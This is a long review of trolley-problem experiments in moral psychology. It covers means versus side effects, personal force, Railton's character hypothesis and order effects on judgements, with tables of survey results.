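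The Loop pair was meant to isolate whether the agent needs the train to hit a man in order to save the others. Ned can send a train onto a side track, where it will hit a man heavy enough to slow it and give five other men time to escape. Oscar faces the same choice, except that the man is standing in front of a heavy object that would slow the train without him. Both agents throw a switch. Of the people who saw one of these stories first, 56% thought Ned's act was permissible and 72% thought Oscar's was.

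That 16-point gap is much smaller than the 78 points between Denise and Frank. A majority also approved of using the man in Loop, as Thomson did. If the gap is real, double effect explains only a small part of what people think about trolley cases.

Greene and his colleagues doubted that the difference between responses to Ned's and Oscar's stories was real. Ned's story describes the victim as a heavy object and Oscar's doesn't, which might by itself put readers off. As printed, the driver also faints in Oscar's story but not in Ned's, a difference unrelated to the principle. When Greene's team wrote its own pair without calling the man an object, the ratings were practically the same. However, their groups had only 152 and 74 people, so they would often miss a small difference. Hauser and colleagues had 2,612 people across the pair. Loop is also unreliable evidence, because people's verdicts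 on it shift with the cases they have read before.

### Pushing the man

To explain Footbridge better, we need to know what is so bad about the push. Greene and his colleagues approached people in public places in New York City and Boston, paid them $3 and asked each to rate one version of the story on a nine-point scale of moral acceptability. In every version, the man's body stops the trolley.

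| How the agent gets the man onto the tracks | Touches him | Uses personal force | Stands near him | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes with his hands | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.89 |
| Pushes with a pole | No | Yes | Yes | 4.15 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside the man | No | No | Yes | 5.14 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a remote switch | No | No | No | 5.02 |

The step from the pole to the nearby switch made a significant difference, but touch and distance did not. Greene and his colleagues therefore think the contact effect that Cushman and colleagues had measured was really an effect of personal force. They got the same pattern from 91 online volunteers with a story in which someone must remove a passenger from an overloaded speedboat to save five swimmers. The volunteers judged it as bad to push him out with an oar as by hand, but less bad to accelerate so that he tumbled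 off the back.

People find it more acceptable to drop the man through a trapdoor than to shove him. This fits poorly with Thomson's 1985 rule, since dropping him surely infringes his rights as much as shoving him does. Kauppinen expected a philosopher's colleagues to attack this same distinction between dropping and shoving.

The next experiment was a two-by-two design like the invented one above. Two of its stories were Loop, where the man stops the trolley, and a version in which a weight behind the man stops it. In the other two, the agent must cross a high, narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will turn the trolley. He runs into a man on the way and knocks him off in one story, and has to push the man out of the way in the other. Greene's team also sorted Cushman's 19 scenarios involving actions into the same four groups and reanalysed the ratings.

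| Kind of harm | Average rating, new stories (nine-point scale) | Average rating, Cushman's scenarios (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect, no personal force | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Means, no personal force | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Side effect, personal force | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Means, personal force | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Personal force and intention interacted in both sets. Force did not make side effects any worse, but people were especially harsh when the agent used force and also intended the harm. When the agent did not use force, it made no difference in the new stories whether the harm was a means, but in Cushman's scenarios harm as a means lowered ratings by 0.7 of a point, compared with 1.6 points when the agent also used force.

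One of the new stories does not fit its label very well. If the man on the narrow bridge vanished, the agent could reach the switch more easily, so by Thomson's test the agent who pushes him is not using him as a means. Greene and his colleagues concede that the push is necessary but the harm, strictly speaking, is not. Perhaps people simply think that a deliberate shove is worse than a collision. The reanalysis of Cushman's scenarios makes the interaction more credible, although only three of those scenarios combined means with personal force.

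Adam Feltz and Joshua May's 2017 meta-analysis of published and unpublished experiments found that people overall judged harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect, in line with the doctrine of double effect. The size of the difference depended mainly on whether the agent had personal contact with the victim, and it was usually small without such contact.

Even the combination of means and force leaves some results unexplained. Greene has since admitted that it doesn't explain why Loop gets higher ratings than the trapdoor, although both use the man without personal force. He also notes that people dislike firing a fake gun at someone, although a trigger is closer to a switch than to a push. Peter Railton's cases raise the further possibility that people are judging what sort of person would do such a thing.

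### Does distance matter after all?

A recent experiment seems to contradict the finding about distance. *Emotional Dynamics in Moral Decision-Making* (Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano, 2024) reports on 261 people who each went through three interactive first-person videos based on Footbridge and chose whether to kill one person or let five die. They could push the victim, shoot him or pull a lever that opened a trapdoor (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*). The closer they were to the victim, the less willing they were to sacrifice him. Guilt, shame and other negative emotions were strongest at close range, and participants reported more intense emotions about the option they had rejected than about the one they had chosen.

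Pushing, shooting and pulling a lever differ in much besides distance. Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2026) therefore ran a second study with 46 new participants, in which the action was always pulling a lever and only the distance shown on screen varied. They report in *The closer you are, the more it hurts* that large differences in perceived distance affected people's choices and small ones did not.

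This result might be reconciled with Greene's. People looking at a diagram may not have felt that a switch beside the man was much closer to him than a remote switch. Or the videos may have created the effect, because people who see the same scene at several distances will almost certainly notice what has changed, while Greene's participants saw only one distance. Forty-six people are also too few to settle the question. The second study may also have confounded distance with how much of the man people could see, since a screen that shows him close up may show more of him. Nagel and Waldmann's *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation* exposed the same kind of problem in the debate about duties to distant strangers. And when researchers gave people a choice with real consequences, proximity made no difference.

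### What people say when asked why

Cushman and colleagues also asked participants to justify their judgements. When a participant had judged a minimal pair as a principle predicted, the researchers showed them the two stories side by side and asked them to justify the difference. An answer counted as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories that could account for the judgements, even one the researchers did not have in mind. Nearly all sufficient answers named the difference the researchers had in mind.

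| Content of the justification | Action pairs | Intention pairs | Contact pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Was unsure how to justify the answers | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a mistake or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

Most people could say that they thought acting was worse than failing to act, but fewer than a third could explain why they had distinguished means from side effects. Hauser and colleagues got a similar result from people who had approved of turning the train but condemned pushing the man. The researchers accepted any answer that named a real difference between the stories, such as that Frank pushes the man, yet only 30% of the usable answers passed. Among people who had read some moral philosophy, 41% passed. Typical failures were "It just seemed reasonable" and answers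 that appealed to the greater number in one case and the wrongness of killing in the other, without trying to reconcile the two.

The Loop pair was harder to study because only 5.8% of the people who saw both stories in one session judged them differently. The researchers went back to people who had seen one story and had answered it as double effect predicts, and showed them the other about 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 33% judged the two stories differently. The researchers discarded blank answers and those that added assumptions, and three of the remaining 23 justifications were sufficient.

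Such evidence counts strongly against the idea that people usually reason from double effect as a rule they know, but it is weaker evidence that the rule is at work unconsciously. The researchers coded 597 people's explanations of the train and the shove and had to set aside 267, for instance because respondents supposed that a man's body could not stop a train or that the five would hear it coming. The researchers suspect that people invent such assumptions afterwards because they cannot explain their judgements. But if some people really read the stories that way, the paired cases differed for them in more than one feature. Greene and his colleagues found a hint of this when they asked participants what would probably happen in real life. Those who expected the plan to go worse than described also rated it less acceptable.

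We can learn more about people's values from the answers about contact. In sixty per cent of the justifications, participants identified a difference that could explain the judgements, but other participants, faced with their own answers, refused to stand by them. One guessed that he or she had been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Contact affects such a person's judgement, but he or she doesn't think it should. We can't yet say the same of the distinction between means and side effects, because people who fail to think of a principle might still endorse it if somebody stated it for them, and these experiments did not test that.

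### Moral grammar or learned rules

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks that moral judgement works much like grammar. English speakers know at once that "the red big bus" sounds wrong, though few can state the rule. According to his theory of a universal moral grammar, the mind first turns a story into a structured description of who did what to whom, what was intended and what merely followed. It then unconsciously applies rules to that description. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2013) explain in *Your Money or Your Life* that Mikhail uses two rules to account for the trolley verdicts: a prohibition of intentional battery and the principle of double effect. In Footbridge the agent commits battery as a means to saving the five, while in Switch the battery is a side effect and the good outweighs it. Mikhail also tested a case in which killing a man would let the bystander save only some railway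 equipment, worth five million dollars, and none of his participants judged the killing permissible.

Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, hold that every human being has a moral faculty of this kind. They take the comparison with grammar from Rawls and the reasoning behind it from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that children hear too little speech to learn a language unless they are born with much of its structure. Hauser and colleagues similarly ask how a child can make the moral judgements she does from so little moral experience. The theory also allows for culture, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* classes it as a hybrid of innate and cultural factors.

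The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have a rival explanation, that people learn the rules from examples and a sensible learner needs fairly few. Suppose a child has heard four scoldings, all for breaking something. She might infer a narrow rule against breaking things or a wider one that also forbids letting them get broken. Both rules fit, but under the wider rule perhaps only half of scoldings would be for breaking something, and the rest would be for standing by. (The half is invented for illustration.) Each example is then twice as likely under the narrow rule. If she began with no preference between the rules, after four examples she should favour the narrow one by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1. She can therefore learn to distinguish doing from allowing without being taught the distinction or born knowing it.

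This explanation works best for the action principle. To learn double effect in the same way, a child would have to hear people condemn harm used as a means but not comparable harm caused as a side effect, and it is not obvious how often that happens.

Much of the evidence cited for a moral grammar fits both views. People learn plenty of rules that they can't state, so their poor justifications do not show that double effect is innate. Hauser and colleagues found the same split between turning the train and shoving the man in every group they could test, across ages, religions and levels of education. But about 84% of the participants in that comparison were from the United States and all of them read English, so they could have learned the same rules. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that some of these patterns of judgement are present by early childhood. That is better evidence for a grammar,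 though young children have already been scolded many times.

A more informative study would teach people an unfamiliar rule from examples and vary the examples. If people extend the rule to omissions once they see an omission condemned, and otherwise apply it only to acts, learning seems sufficient to explain the distinction. If they still separate acts from omissions, or means from side effects, when the examples give them no reason to, they already had the distinction before the study. Comparing children whose parents explain and enforce rules differently would test the same thing outside the laboratory.

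The pattern may also arise without any special moral rules. Cushman and Young (2011) propose that acting, using someone and touching him affect our non-moral judgements about what the agent caused and intended, and that our moral judgements follow from these. If so, the same three distinctions should appear when an experimenter asks only who caused what.

### Harms other than death

Nearly all these experiments are about killing, though the principles they test are supposed to cover harm in general. Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich tested a non-lethal harm in 2007, using a virus that causes paraplegia. People were much more willing to redirect the virus from four patients to one than to save the four by taking bone marrow from a patient whom the procedure would paralyse.

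Gold and colleagues tested the point more thoroughly. They moved Switch and Footbridge to a mine and varied the harm the trolley would do. Each of 546 volunteers, most of them British, read one version. In the property version, rucksacks containing phones and laptops lay on the track, and the agent could push another rucksack into the trolley's path. For money, jobs and distress, the researchers needed a different story, which they set in a nude sauna in Finland. A faulty camera is about to broadcast five bathers on the internet. Peter can switch the broadcast to another sauna with one person in it, or push a sixth person in front of the lens. About 400 people took part in the sauna study.

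| Story and harm | Not wrong to use the switch | Not wrong to push | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine: death | 85% | 18% | 67 |
| Mine: loss of legs | 86% | 23% | 63 |
| Mine: broken legs | 89% | 28% | 61 |
| Mine: severe bruising | 83% | 14% | 69 |
| Mine: damaged property | 92% | 70% | 22 |
| Sauna: death | 64% | 20% | 44 |
| Sauna: loss of job | 70% | 43% | 27 |
| Sauna: loss of £10,000 | 78% | 33% | 45 |
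| Sauna: emotional distress | 50% | 22% | 28 |

People drew the distinction for every kind of harm. More surprisingly, the severity of the injury mattered little in the mine case. They objected to pushing a man about as often when he would be bruised as when he would die, even though the push would spare five others the same fate. This suggests that people do not object to Footbridge mainly out of a special horror of killing. It also fits Mikhail's theory, because the push is battery whether or not the victim survives.

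The theory fits the rucksack case less well. Battery can be committed only against a person, so the theory makes no prediction about rucksacks, yet 22 points of the gap remained. The cause of that remainder must be more general than a rule about violence to persons. The objection may disappear when the stakes are smaller still. Gold and colleagues cite an experiment by Nichols and Ron Mallon in which a girl, against her mother's orders, throws one of her mother's teacups at a toy truck to save five others, and 92% of participants found this permissible all things considered.

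These comparisons all change both the switch to a push and the side effect to a means, so they can't show which change matters for money or jobs. Approval also varied with the setting. It was 85% for the switch when a trolley would kill the miners and 64% when religious extremists would assassinate the bathers, although the numbers of deaths were the same. Gold and colleagues had a practical reason to study money in particular. Experimenters can't stage the deadly cases for real, but economists routinely let participants gain and lose small sums, and the survey gives them some reason to expect the familiar pattern when the money is real.

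## Railton's cases and the hypothesis that people judge character

Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, looked for influences on trolley judgements other than personal force and using someone as a means. Instead of using minimal pairs, he wrote cases that differ from Footbridge in many ways at once. He presented them to his introductory ethics classes, then asked the students what they thought of someone who would act that way. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) suggests that people who judge these cases are partly judging the agent's character.

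### Beckon, Wave and Bus

**Beckon.** The trolley is heading for five workers. You are some distance away and can't turn it or warn them. A large man is standing on the far side of the track, facing you, and a signal box hides the trolley from him. If you beckon to him, he will step onto the track and die, and his body will stop the trolley.

**Wave.** This time the five workers are facing you. If you wave them to one side, they will step off the track and escape. But another worker, who is closer to you and does not see the trolley, will also see you wave, step onto the track and die.

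**Bus.** Suicide bombers have been attacking buses in the city you are visiting. You are getting off a crowded bus beside a large man, and the doors are about to close, when you see someone with bombs under his coat running to get on. If you push the large man hard into the bomber, both of them will fall onto the pavement and die in the explosion. You will fall back into the bus, where the doors will protect you and the other passengers. If you just get off, you and the large man will be safe, but the explosion will kill the bomber and five passengers.

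The students answered anonymously on handheld devices, usually within 10 to 30 seconds, and then saw a bar chart of the class's answers. Railton asked them whether they *should* act, not whether they may. He also asked whether they would trust a friend or roommate more, the same or less after learning that this person had acted. The table gives the results from his most recent class, in which 33 to 45 students answered each question.

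| Case | Personal force | Victim is a means | Should act | Would trust more / same / less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 85% | 26% / 56% / 18% |
| Wave | No | No | 87% | 20% / 68% / 13% |
| Loop | No | Yes | 90% | not reported |
| Beckon | No | Yes | 42% | 0% / 21% / 79% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 41% | 0% / 21% / 78% |
| Bus | Yes | Yes | 70% | 41% / 39% / 20% |

### What the cases put in doubt

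If people object to acting in Footbridge because it involves personal force, they should accept it in Beckon, where nobody touches anybody, and object to it in Bus. The class instead objected in Beckon and approved in Bus. A rule against using people as a means fits the answers better because it separates Beckon from Wave, but it also forbids acting in Loop and Bus, which most students approved of. Greene's combination of means and force correctly predicts the students' judgements about Loop, but not those about Beckon or Bus.

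The cases also pose a problem for a newer theory, proposed by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in 2013, that we reject the push through something like habit. Railton explains the idea with his cellar light. He always flips the switch at the top of the stairs, even when the bulb has burned out and he is going down to replace it. The action has acquired a value that no longer depends on what it will achieve this time. Shoving people usually ends badly, so shoving may have acquired a negative value in the same way. But then the shove in Bus should bother people too. And if they had somehow acquired an aversion to encouraging hand gestures, Wave should bother them as much as Beckon.

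Railton's second objection is that habits fade. He would stop flipping the switch after a few weeks without a working bulb, whereas philosophers have been thinking about Footbridge for decades and still feel that pushing is worse. This objection is less convincing, because thinking about Footbridge doesn't give anyone experience of shoves that turn out well, so it wouldn't retrain the habit. And his students did change their answers. By the end of a recent term, 56% of the 54 who answered said that you should push the man.

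Railton polled his ethics class by a show of hands, a method he himself says is far from any approved experimental protocol. In Beckon, 16 students said yes and 22 said no. Even if students in general were evenly divided, a class of 38 would split at least that unevenly about four times in ten, so the poll does not establish that most people would refuse to beckon. Blumenthal-Barby, in *In Defense of Intuition*, gives rounder figures from a lecture Railton delivered in March 2016, with only about 30% willing to beckon. The 45-point gap between Wave and Beckon is far too large to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect how he ran the poll. The students had seen how their classmates answered earlier questions, their teacher was acting out the gestures, and he did not assign the cases at random.

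Class polls are better at refuting sweeping claims. If 70% of even a single class accept a plan that involves shoving a man to his death, that is evidence against a theory on which people always reject such plans. Railton could also ask the same students new questions and repeat old ones weeks later, which isn't possible in most surveys.

### What sort of person would push?

According to Railton, students who hear one of these cases quickly imagine acting it out, from several points of view, and get a sense of how the act would feel, how it would look to others and how they would explain it afterwards. Pushing the man feels awful and looks callous. We can imagine bystanders in Switch yelling at us to throw the switch, but hardly anyone in Footbridge yelling "Quick—throw the man!" Most people would find it very hard to push him, so someone who does probably has less of the feeling that holds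 the rest of us back, and we trust him less. A person could turn the trolley without any such deficiency. The students' sense that pushing is wrong comes at least partly from this picture of the person who does it.

The students' answers about trust do not merely repeat their verdicts, as they would if students simply distrusted anyone who did what they thought was wrong. In Footbridge, 41% of the class said that you should push the man, but not one student would trust a friend more for having done so. If the same students answered both questions, at least 19% of them thought both that one should push and that they would trust a friend less for pushing. But this also means that a person can distrust the agent and still approve of the act, so the hypothesis has to explain why distrust decides the verdict for some students and not for others.

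Railton also asked the students which of the possible victims had seemed closest when they pictured the scene. In Footbridge 58% named the one man, and in Beckon 65% did, although he is on the other side of the track. Only 28% named the one person in Switch, and 16% in Wave. Railton's explanation is that you can lure the man in Beckon only by getting him to understand and trust your gesture, so you have to deal with him as a person. In Bus, 53% felt closest to the five passengers. There you are one of a group under attack, and pushing the man can feel like a desperate form of collective self-defence.

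Railton says that much of this is speculation, and he gave his account of Bus after seeing the answers. If the class had refused to push the man into the bomber, he could just as easily have said that only a callous person could do it.

Railton cites some outside evidence that the distrust is reasonable. In several experiments, people who were more willing to push scored higher on measures of psychopathy, and in another, people were more willing to push the more alcohol they had in their blood. These are correlations across groups, so they don't show that the two-fifths of an ethics class who would push are psychopathic or drunk.

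### Where character and means part ways

A rule about means considers only how the plan works. The character hypothesis makes further predictions:

- Two plans that both use the victim can get opposite verdicts, if only one of them takes a callous person to carry out.
- Luring a man who trusts your signal should seem worse than using him without any such betrayal, as in Loop.
- How far people trust the agent should predict their verdicts even when means and force stay the same.
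- Information about the agent, such as obvious anguish or a history of cruelty, should change people's verdicts on an otherwise identical act.
- People should be reluctant to rely on someone who would push, including when their own money is at stake.
- The difference between cases should shrink when no individual has to do the deed.

Railton tried the last of these with self-driving cars. Of his students, 82% thought that a car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians even if it killed another pedestrian, but only 38% thought so if swerving into a wall would kill the car's rider. At the next class he asked whose viewpoint they had taken, and 66% had imagined themselves in the car. After seeing that result, 57% favoured sacrificing the rider, and a week later 63% did. Railton concludes that the difference largely disappeared because there was no driver whose psychology they had to worry about.

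This is weak support for his view. A gap of 19 points remained, and telling students that most of them had pictured themselves in the passenger seat is a fairly strong hint. More importantly, the rider and the lone pedestrian both die as side effects. A rule about means therefore predicts no gap either, so the smaller gap is not evidence against it.

In 2016, the psychologists Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested the prediction about money in five studies of how people regard someone who accepts a sacrifice and someone who refuses it. Some participants played a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to hand over, the sum grows on the way, and the recipient decides how much to give back. Handing over a lot makes sense only if you expect the recipient to be fair. Participants rated those who refused the sacrifice as more moral and more trustworthy, and trusted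 them more in the game.

People evidently draw conclusions about someone's character from their answer to a dilemma, but this does not show that they reach their own answers by judging character. Someone might condemn the push because it breaks a rule, and then distrust people who break rules. For Railton to be right, people must judge the act by the character of the person who would do it, and the games are equally compatible with the reverse.

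### The registered report

Beckon differs from Wave in another way that Railton did not control for. The man in Beckon is a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the one who dies in Wave is a side effect. McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, set out to separate this difference from the difference between the gestures. (Everett was one of the researchers.)

The researchers began with a pilot study and registered its main predictions in advance. They wrote a second version of each story. In the new Wave, you wave to a lone worker so that he steps onto the track and his body stops the trolley. In the new Beckon, you beckon five workers to safety, and another worker sees you and steps into the trolley's path. They analysed answers from 305 students at the University of Limerick, who each judged all four stories. In their statistical model, whether the agent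 waved or beckoned changed approval by no more than two percentage points, while making the victim a means of stopping the trolley lowered it by 55 to 58 points.

Trust followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' average trust in a friend who had acted was 3.9 when the victim was used as a means and 5.3 when his death was a side effect. It was 4.6 for both gestures.

McHugh and colleagues conclude that the distinction between means and side effects most likely produced Railton's result. They are right that the gesture itself is irrelevant, but Railton could reply that their new stories still vary betrayal together with means. In both stories where the victim is a means, the agent signals to him and relies on him to respond. In the other two, the agent signals to the five, and the victim merely happens to see it. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether people object to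 the betrayal or to the use of the victim as a means. Loop could help separate the two, because the agent uses the man without deceiving him, but it is also the case where Railton's class looks most unusual. He found 90% approval, against 56% in Hauser and colleagues' much larger survey, which asked only whether the act was permissible. If the true figure is nearer theirs, the contrast between Loop and Beckon mostly disappears, which removes much of the support for the betrayal explanation.

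The main study was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. It predicted that people would approve less when the agent used personal force and less when the victim was a means. It also predicted that they would approve more when they would trust someone who had acted, and when they scored high on "instrumental harm", a questionnaire measure of willingness to harm some people for the sake of others. The final sample was 2,213 people, 719 of them recruited in Ireland and the rest through an online panel in Britain and the United States. Each answered one version of four dilemmas: a trolley case, Bus, a case about a driver who must swerve, and a case about a bomber on an escalator. Together, the four covered every combination of means and force. The researchers' model implies these rates of approval:

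| | Victim harmed as a side effect | Victim harmed as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **No personal force** | 79% | 55% |
| **Personal force** | 67% | 47% |

All four predictions held. Making the victim a means had about twice the effect of using force. Force lowered approval by 8 points when the harm was a means and by 12 when it was a side effect, whereas in Greene's experiment force did not matter when the harm was a side effect. This difference may not mean much, because the stories were not spread evenly across the four conditions. Every version of Bus involved force and no version of the driving case did, so a difference between the stories can look like an effect of force.

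Most people still approved of pushing the man in Bus, as Railton claimed, but the majority was smaller. In his version, where the man's body blocks the bomber, 55.9% said that you should push. In a new version, you push the man out of your way so that you can block the door yourself, and 71.8% approved. In the escalator case, most people refused to push a man down onto the bomber. Both this case and Railton's version of Bus involve force and using the victim, so neither feature can explain why people judge them differently. McHugh and colleagues suggest that jostling in a bus doorway is familiar, whereas pushing someone down an escalator is not. That explanation sounds closer to Cushman's theory of habit than to a judgement of character.

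Trust predicted approval even after the researchers controlled for means, force and how wrong people thought the act was. For each extra point of trust in the person who had acted, people were about 6 percentage points more likely to approve if that person was a friend, 4 if a romantic partner and 2 if a politician. Railton would expect this, but participants rated the agents after giving their own answers, and someone who has just said that you should push may be reluctant to call a friend untrustworthy for agreeing. McHugh and colleagues accept that their design cannot show which judgement influences which. An experiment that varied what people knew about the agent but kept the act the same would be a better test.

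People who scored higher on impartial concern for everyone's welfare were more willing to approve of the sacrifice, as were those who scored higher on acceptance of instrumental harm. This finding also counts against the simple view that people who approve of pushing are callous. An observer who hears only someone's answer cannot tell which of the two attitudes explains it.

### Greene's reply

If people do judge the agent's character, should we trust their verdicts more? Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, had already defended moral intuitions by arguing that the feelings behind them come from a flexible learning system rather than from fixed, automatic responses. One of his examples is a defence lawyer who has a strong case but senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. She could not have explained at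 first what was wrong, but her feeling drew on years of experience.

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, agrees with much of this, and has come to think that learning plays the dominant part in our reactions to trolley cases. But he objects that learning produces good intuitions only if the learner has experience of cases like those she will judge and gets feedback that reflects her values. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but be useless at ice fishing in Manitoba. Pushing people off bridges nearly always does great harm, so we learn to recoil from it. Footbridge reverses the usual connection between the act and its results. Our horror was formed by ordinary cases and persists even when we are told that the push will save five lives, though we can decide to overrule it. Greene says such intuitions give "the right answers to the wrong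 questions".

Bus is some evidence against Greene's view. Hardly anyone has ever shoved a stranger into a suicide bomber, and the shove is as violent as the one in Footbridge, yet most people approve of it. Greene can answer that people feel the same horror in both cases and overrule it more often in Bus. He would then need to explain why they do, whereas Railton offers a reason for the different verdicts.

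On the other hand, Railton's explanation seems to give Greene the support he needs. If students say no to Footbridge because they would not trust a person who pushed, they are sensibly answering a question about friends and roommates instead of the one they were asked, which was whether to let five people die.

Railton does not think that this makes the reaction irrational. Many moral theories evaluate people's characters before their acts, and even utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill cared about which feelings a society should cultivate. The dispositions that make people good friends and decent neighbours may also make them unable to push a man off a bridge, and we may be better off with such people around us. He adds that this need not be a decisive reason to let the five die. A student can conclude that she should push the man and still be right to sense that her reluctance comes from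 something worth keeping. Blumenthal-Barby points out that learning that we judge acts by asking who would do them does not settle whether we should judge them that way.

The possibility matters to the study of moral attitudes whichever of the two philosophers is right. Someone who answers "no" to Footbridge may believe that pushing the man is wrong, or may not want to be around people who could do it. An ordinary survey would count Railton's 19% as supporters of pushing, and only the question about trust shows that they would think less of a friend who agreed with them.

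## Whether judgements hold across order, wording and country

A moral attitude is supposed to last, so someone with a settled view about turning the trolley should give roughly the same answer whether she reads Switch before or after Footbridge, and whether the question mentions the people she would save or the person she would kill. If her answer depends on such things, it is weak evidence of a lasting attitude. But it is hard to be sure that order and wording are irrelevant, because people can also change their answers for good reasons.

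### The order of the cases

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that reading Footbridge first made people less willing to approve of turning the trolley in Switch, but reading Switch first did not change their judgement of the push. In one of these experiments, by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of participants accepted turning the trolley when Switch came first, and 78% did when it came after Footbridge. Just under half accepted the push in either order. The philosopher Alastair Norcross had seen something similar in his classes, where fewer students approved of turning the trolley if he had told them about Transplant first.

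Wiegmann and his colleagues then tried to make the effect as strong as they could. They recruited 50 people at the University of Göttingen to judge five cases in which a railway employee can save three workers by killing one stranger. Participants rated whether he should, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). Half began with Footbridge and ended with Switch, and the other half judged the cases in reverse order. The three cases in between, Trap, Redirect and Run Over, changed the story a little at a time. As a baseline, another 100 students had each rated one of the five cases.

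| Case | Judged alone | In a series starting with Switch | In a series starting with Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

The average rating of Footbridge was identical in both orders. The average rating of Switch was 1.4 points lower when it came last than when it came first, a drop of nearly a full standard deviation, and the share of people who thought Karl should act fell from 68% to 32%. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push in Footbridge, only three had changed to yes by the time they reached Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of acting in Switch, 11 had changed to no by the time they reached Footbridge.

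With 25 people in each group, the true size of the effect could be much smaller or larger. The researchers suspect that the effect was so strong because each case closely resembled the one before, so participants found no obvious place to change their answer. That is plausible, but they did not check it by running a version without the small steps.

In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found that judgements about Loop also depend on order. People approved less of turning the trolley when they had just read Footbridge than when they had just read Switch. They argue that this undermines Loop as evidence, which matters because Thomson used the case against double effect. She introduced Loop straight after Switch, the order more favourable to her verdict. Foot's gas case still counts against the doctrine, but it would be worth testing whether judgements about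 that case depend on order too.

### Why Footbridge changes Switch and not the reverse

Footbridge was already rated near the bottom of the scale, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because Switch should have raised the rating and there was plenty of room above 2.16.

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that we feel more need to justify forbidding something than allowing it. Parents give a child a reason for not playing with knives, but they don't explain why she may breathe. Someone who condemns the push in Footbridge may therefore form a rule such as "You must not kill an innocent person", which also forbids turning the trolley in Switch. Someone who approves of turning the trolley may never form a rule. If she had settled on "save as many people as possible", she would have applied it to Footbridge too, and most people evidently didn't.

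Lanteri and his colleagues proposed instead that Footbridge provokes a strong emotion, which keeps the verdict on the push stable and then influences the verdict on the next case. Switch provokes less emotion, so the verdict on it changes more easily. The two explanations are compatible, since people may apply a rule to the next case only when they also feel strongly about it. The Göttingen ratings aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

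One reply from defenders of trolley judgements is that most answers do not change. In Lanteri's experiment, the order changed the proportion approving in Switch by 16 percentage points, so as many as 84 people in 100 may have given the same answer in either order. But 16 is only the minimum number whose answers depended on order. If some people became more willing to turn the trolley after reading Footbridge while others became less willing, these changes would partly cancel out in the percentages.

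The other reply is that people learn from the earlier case. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) found that considering a single moral dilemma can lead people to revise a moral belief, and experiments by Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that people who see two dilemmas together try to be consistent. Perhaps people who read Footbridge first notice that the man on the side track in Switch did not volunteer to die either, which is roughly what came to trouble Thomson. In that case, the order of the cases is itself irrelevant but leads people to notice something relevant.

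The learning explanation could be tested by letting people revise their ratings. If it is correct, those who start with Switch should want to lower their rating after reading Footbridge, and the two groups should end up with about the same ratings. The Göttingen software did not let anyone change an earlier rating. Even if people are learning, though, their first answer still isn't good evidence of an attitude, because many of them had not made up their minds about Switch when they gave it.

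### Do philosophers do better?

Philosophers often respond to such findings with the expertise defence. They argue that lay people have no practice in judging imaginary cases, so their wavering does not show that trained philosophers waver too. Kauppinen's argument about training is a version of this defence.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested the defence by giving pairs of cases in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities (Schwitzgebel, *instability of philosophers judgments*, 2011). In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they report that order affected all three groups by a similar amount.

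Schwitzgebel and Cushman then ran a larger study, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, which was designed to give philosophers every chance to avoid bias. They emailed members of American university departments, and 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects took part. Everyone rated Switch and either Footbridge or the trapdoor version on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

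| Case | Average when read first | Average when read second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

An effect size of 0.62 means that, if one person read Switch second and another read it first, the one who read it second will give the harsher rating about two times in three, compared with one time in two if order had no effect. The average rating of turning the trolley also crosses the midpoint, from mildly good when Switch comes first to mildly bad when it comes second. The sample was large enough to detect a slight shift in Footbridge too, so the claim that order never affects Footbridge is too strong, although order affects Switch far more.

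Order also changed whether people distinguished the cases. The share who gave Switch and Footbridge the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Footbridge came first. The trolley problem is about the difference between these two verdicts, so this is the more worrying result for anyone who wants to explain it.

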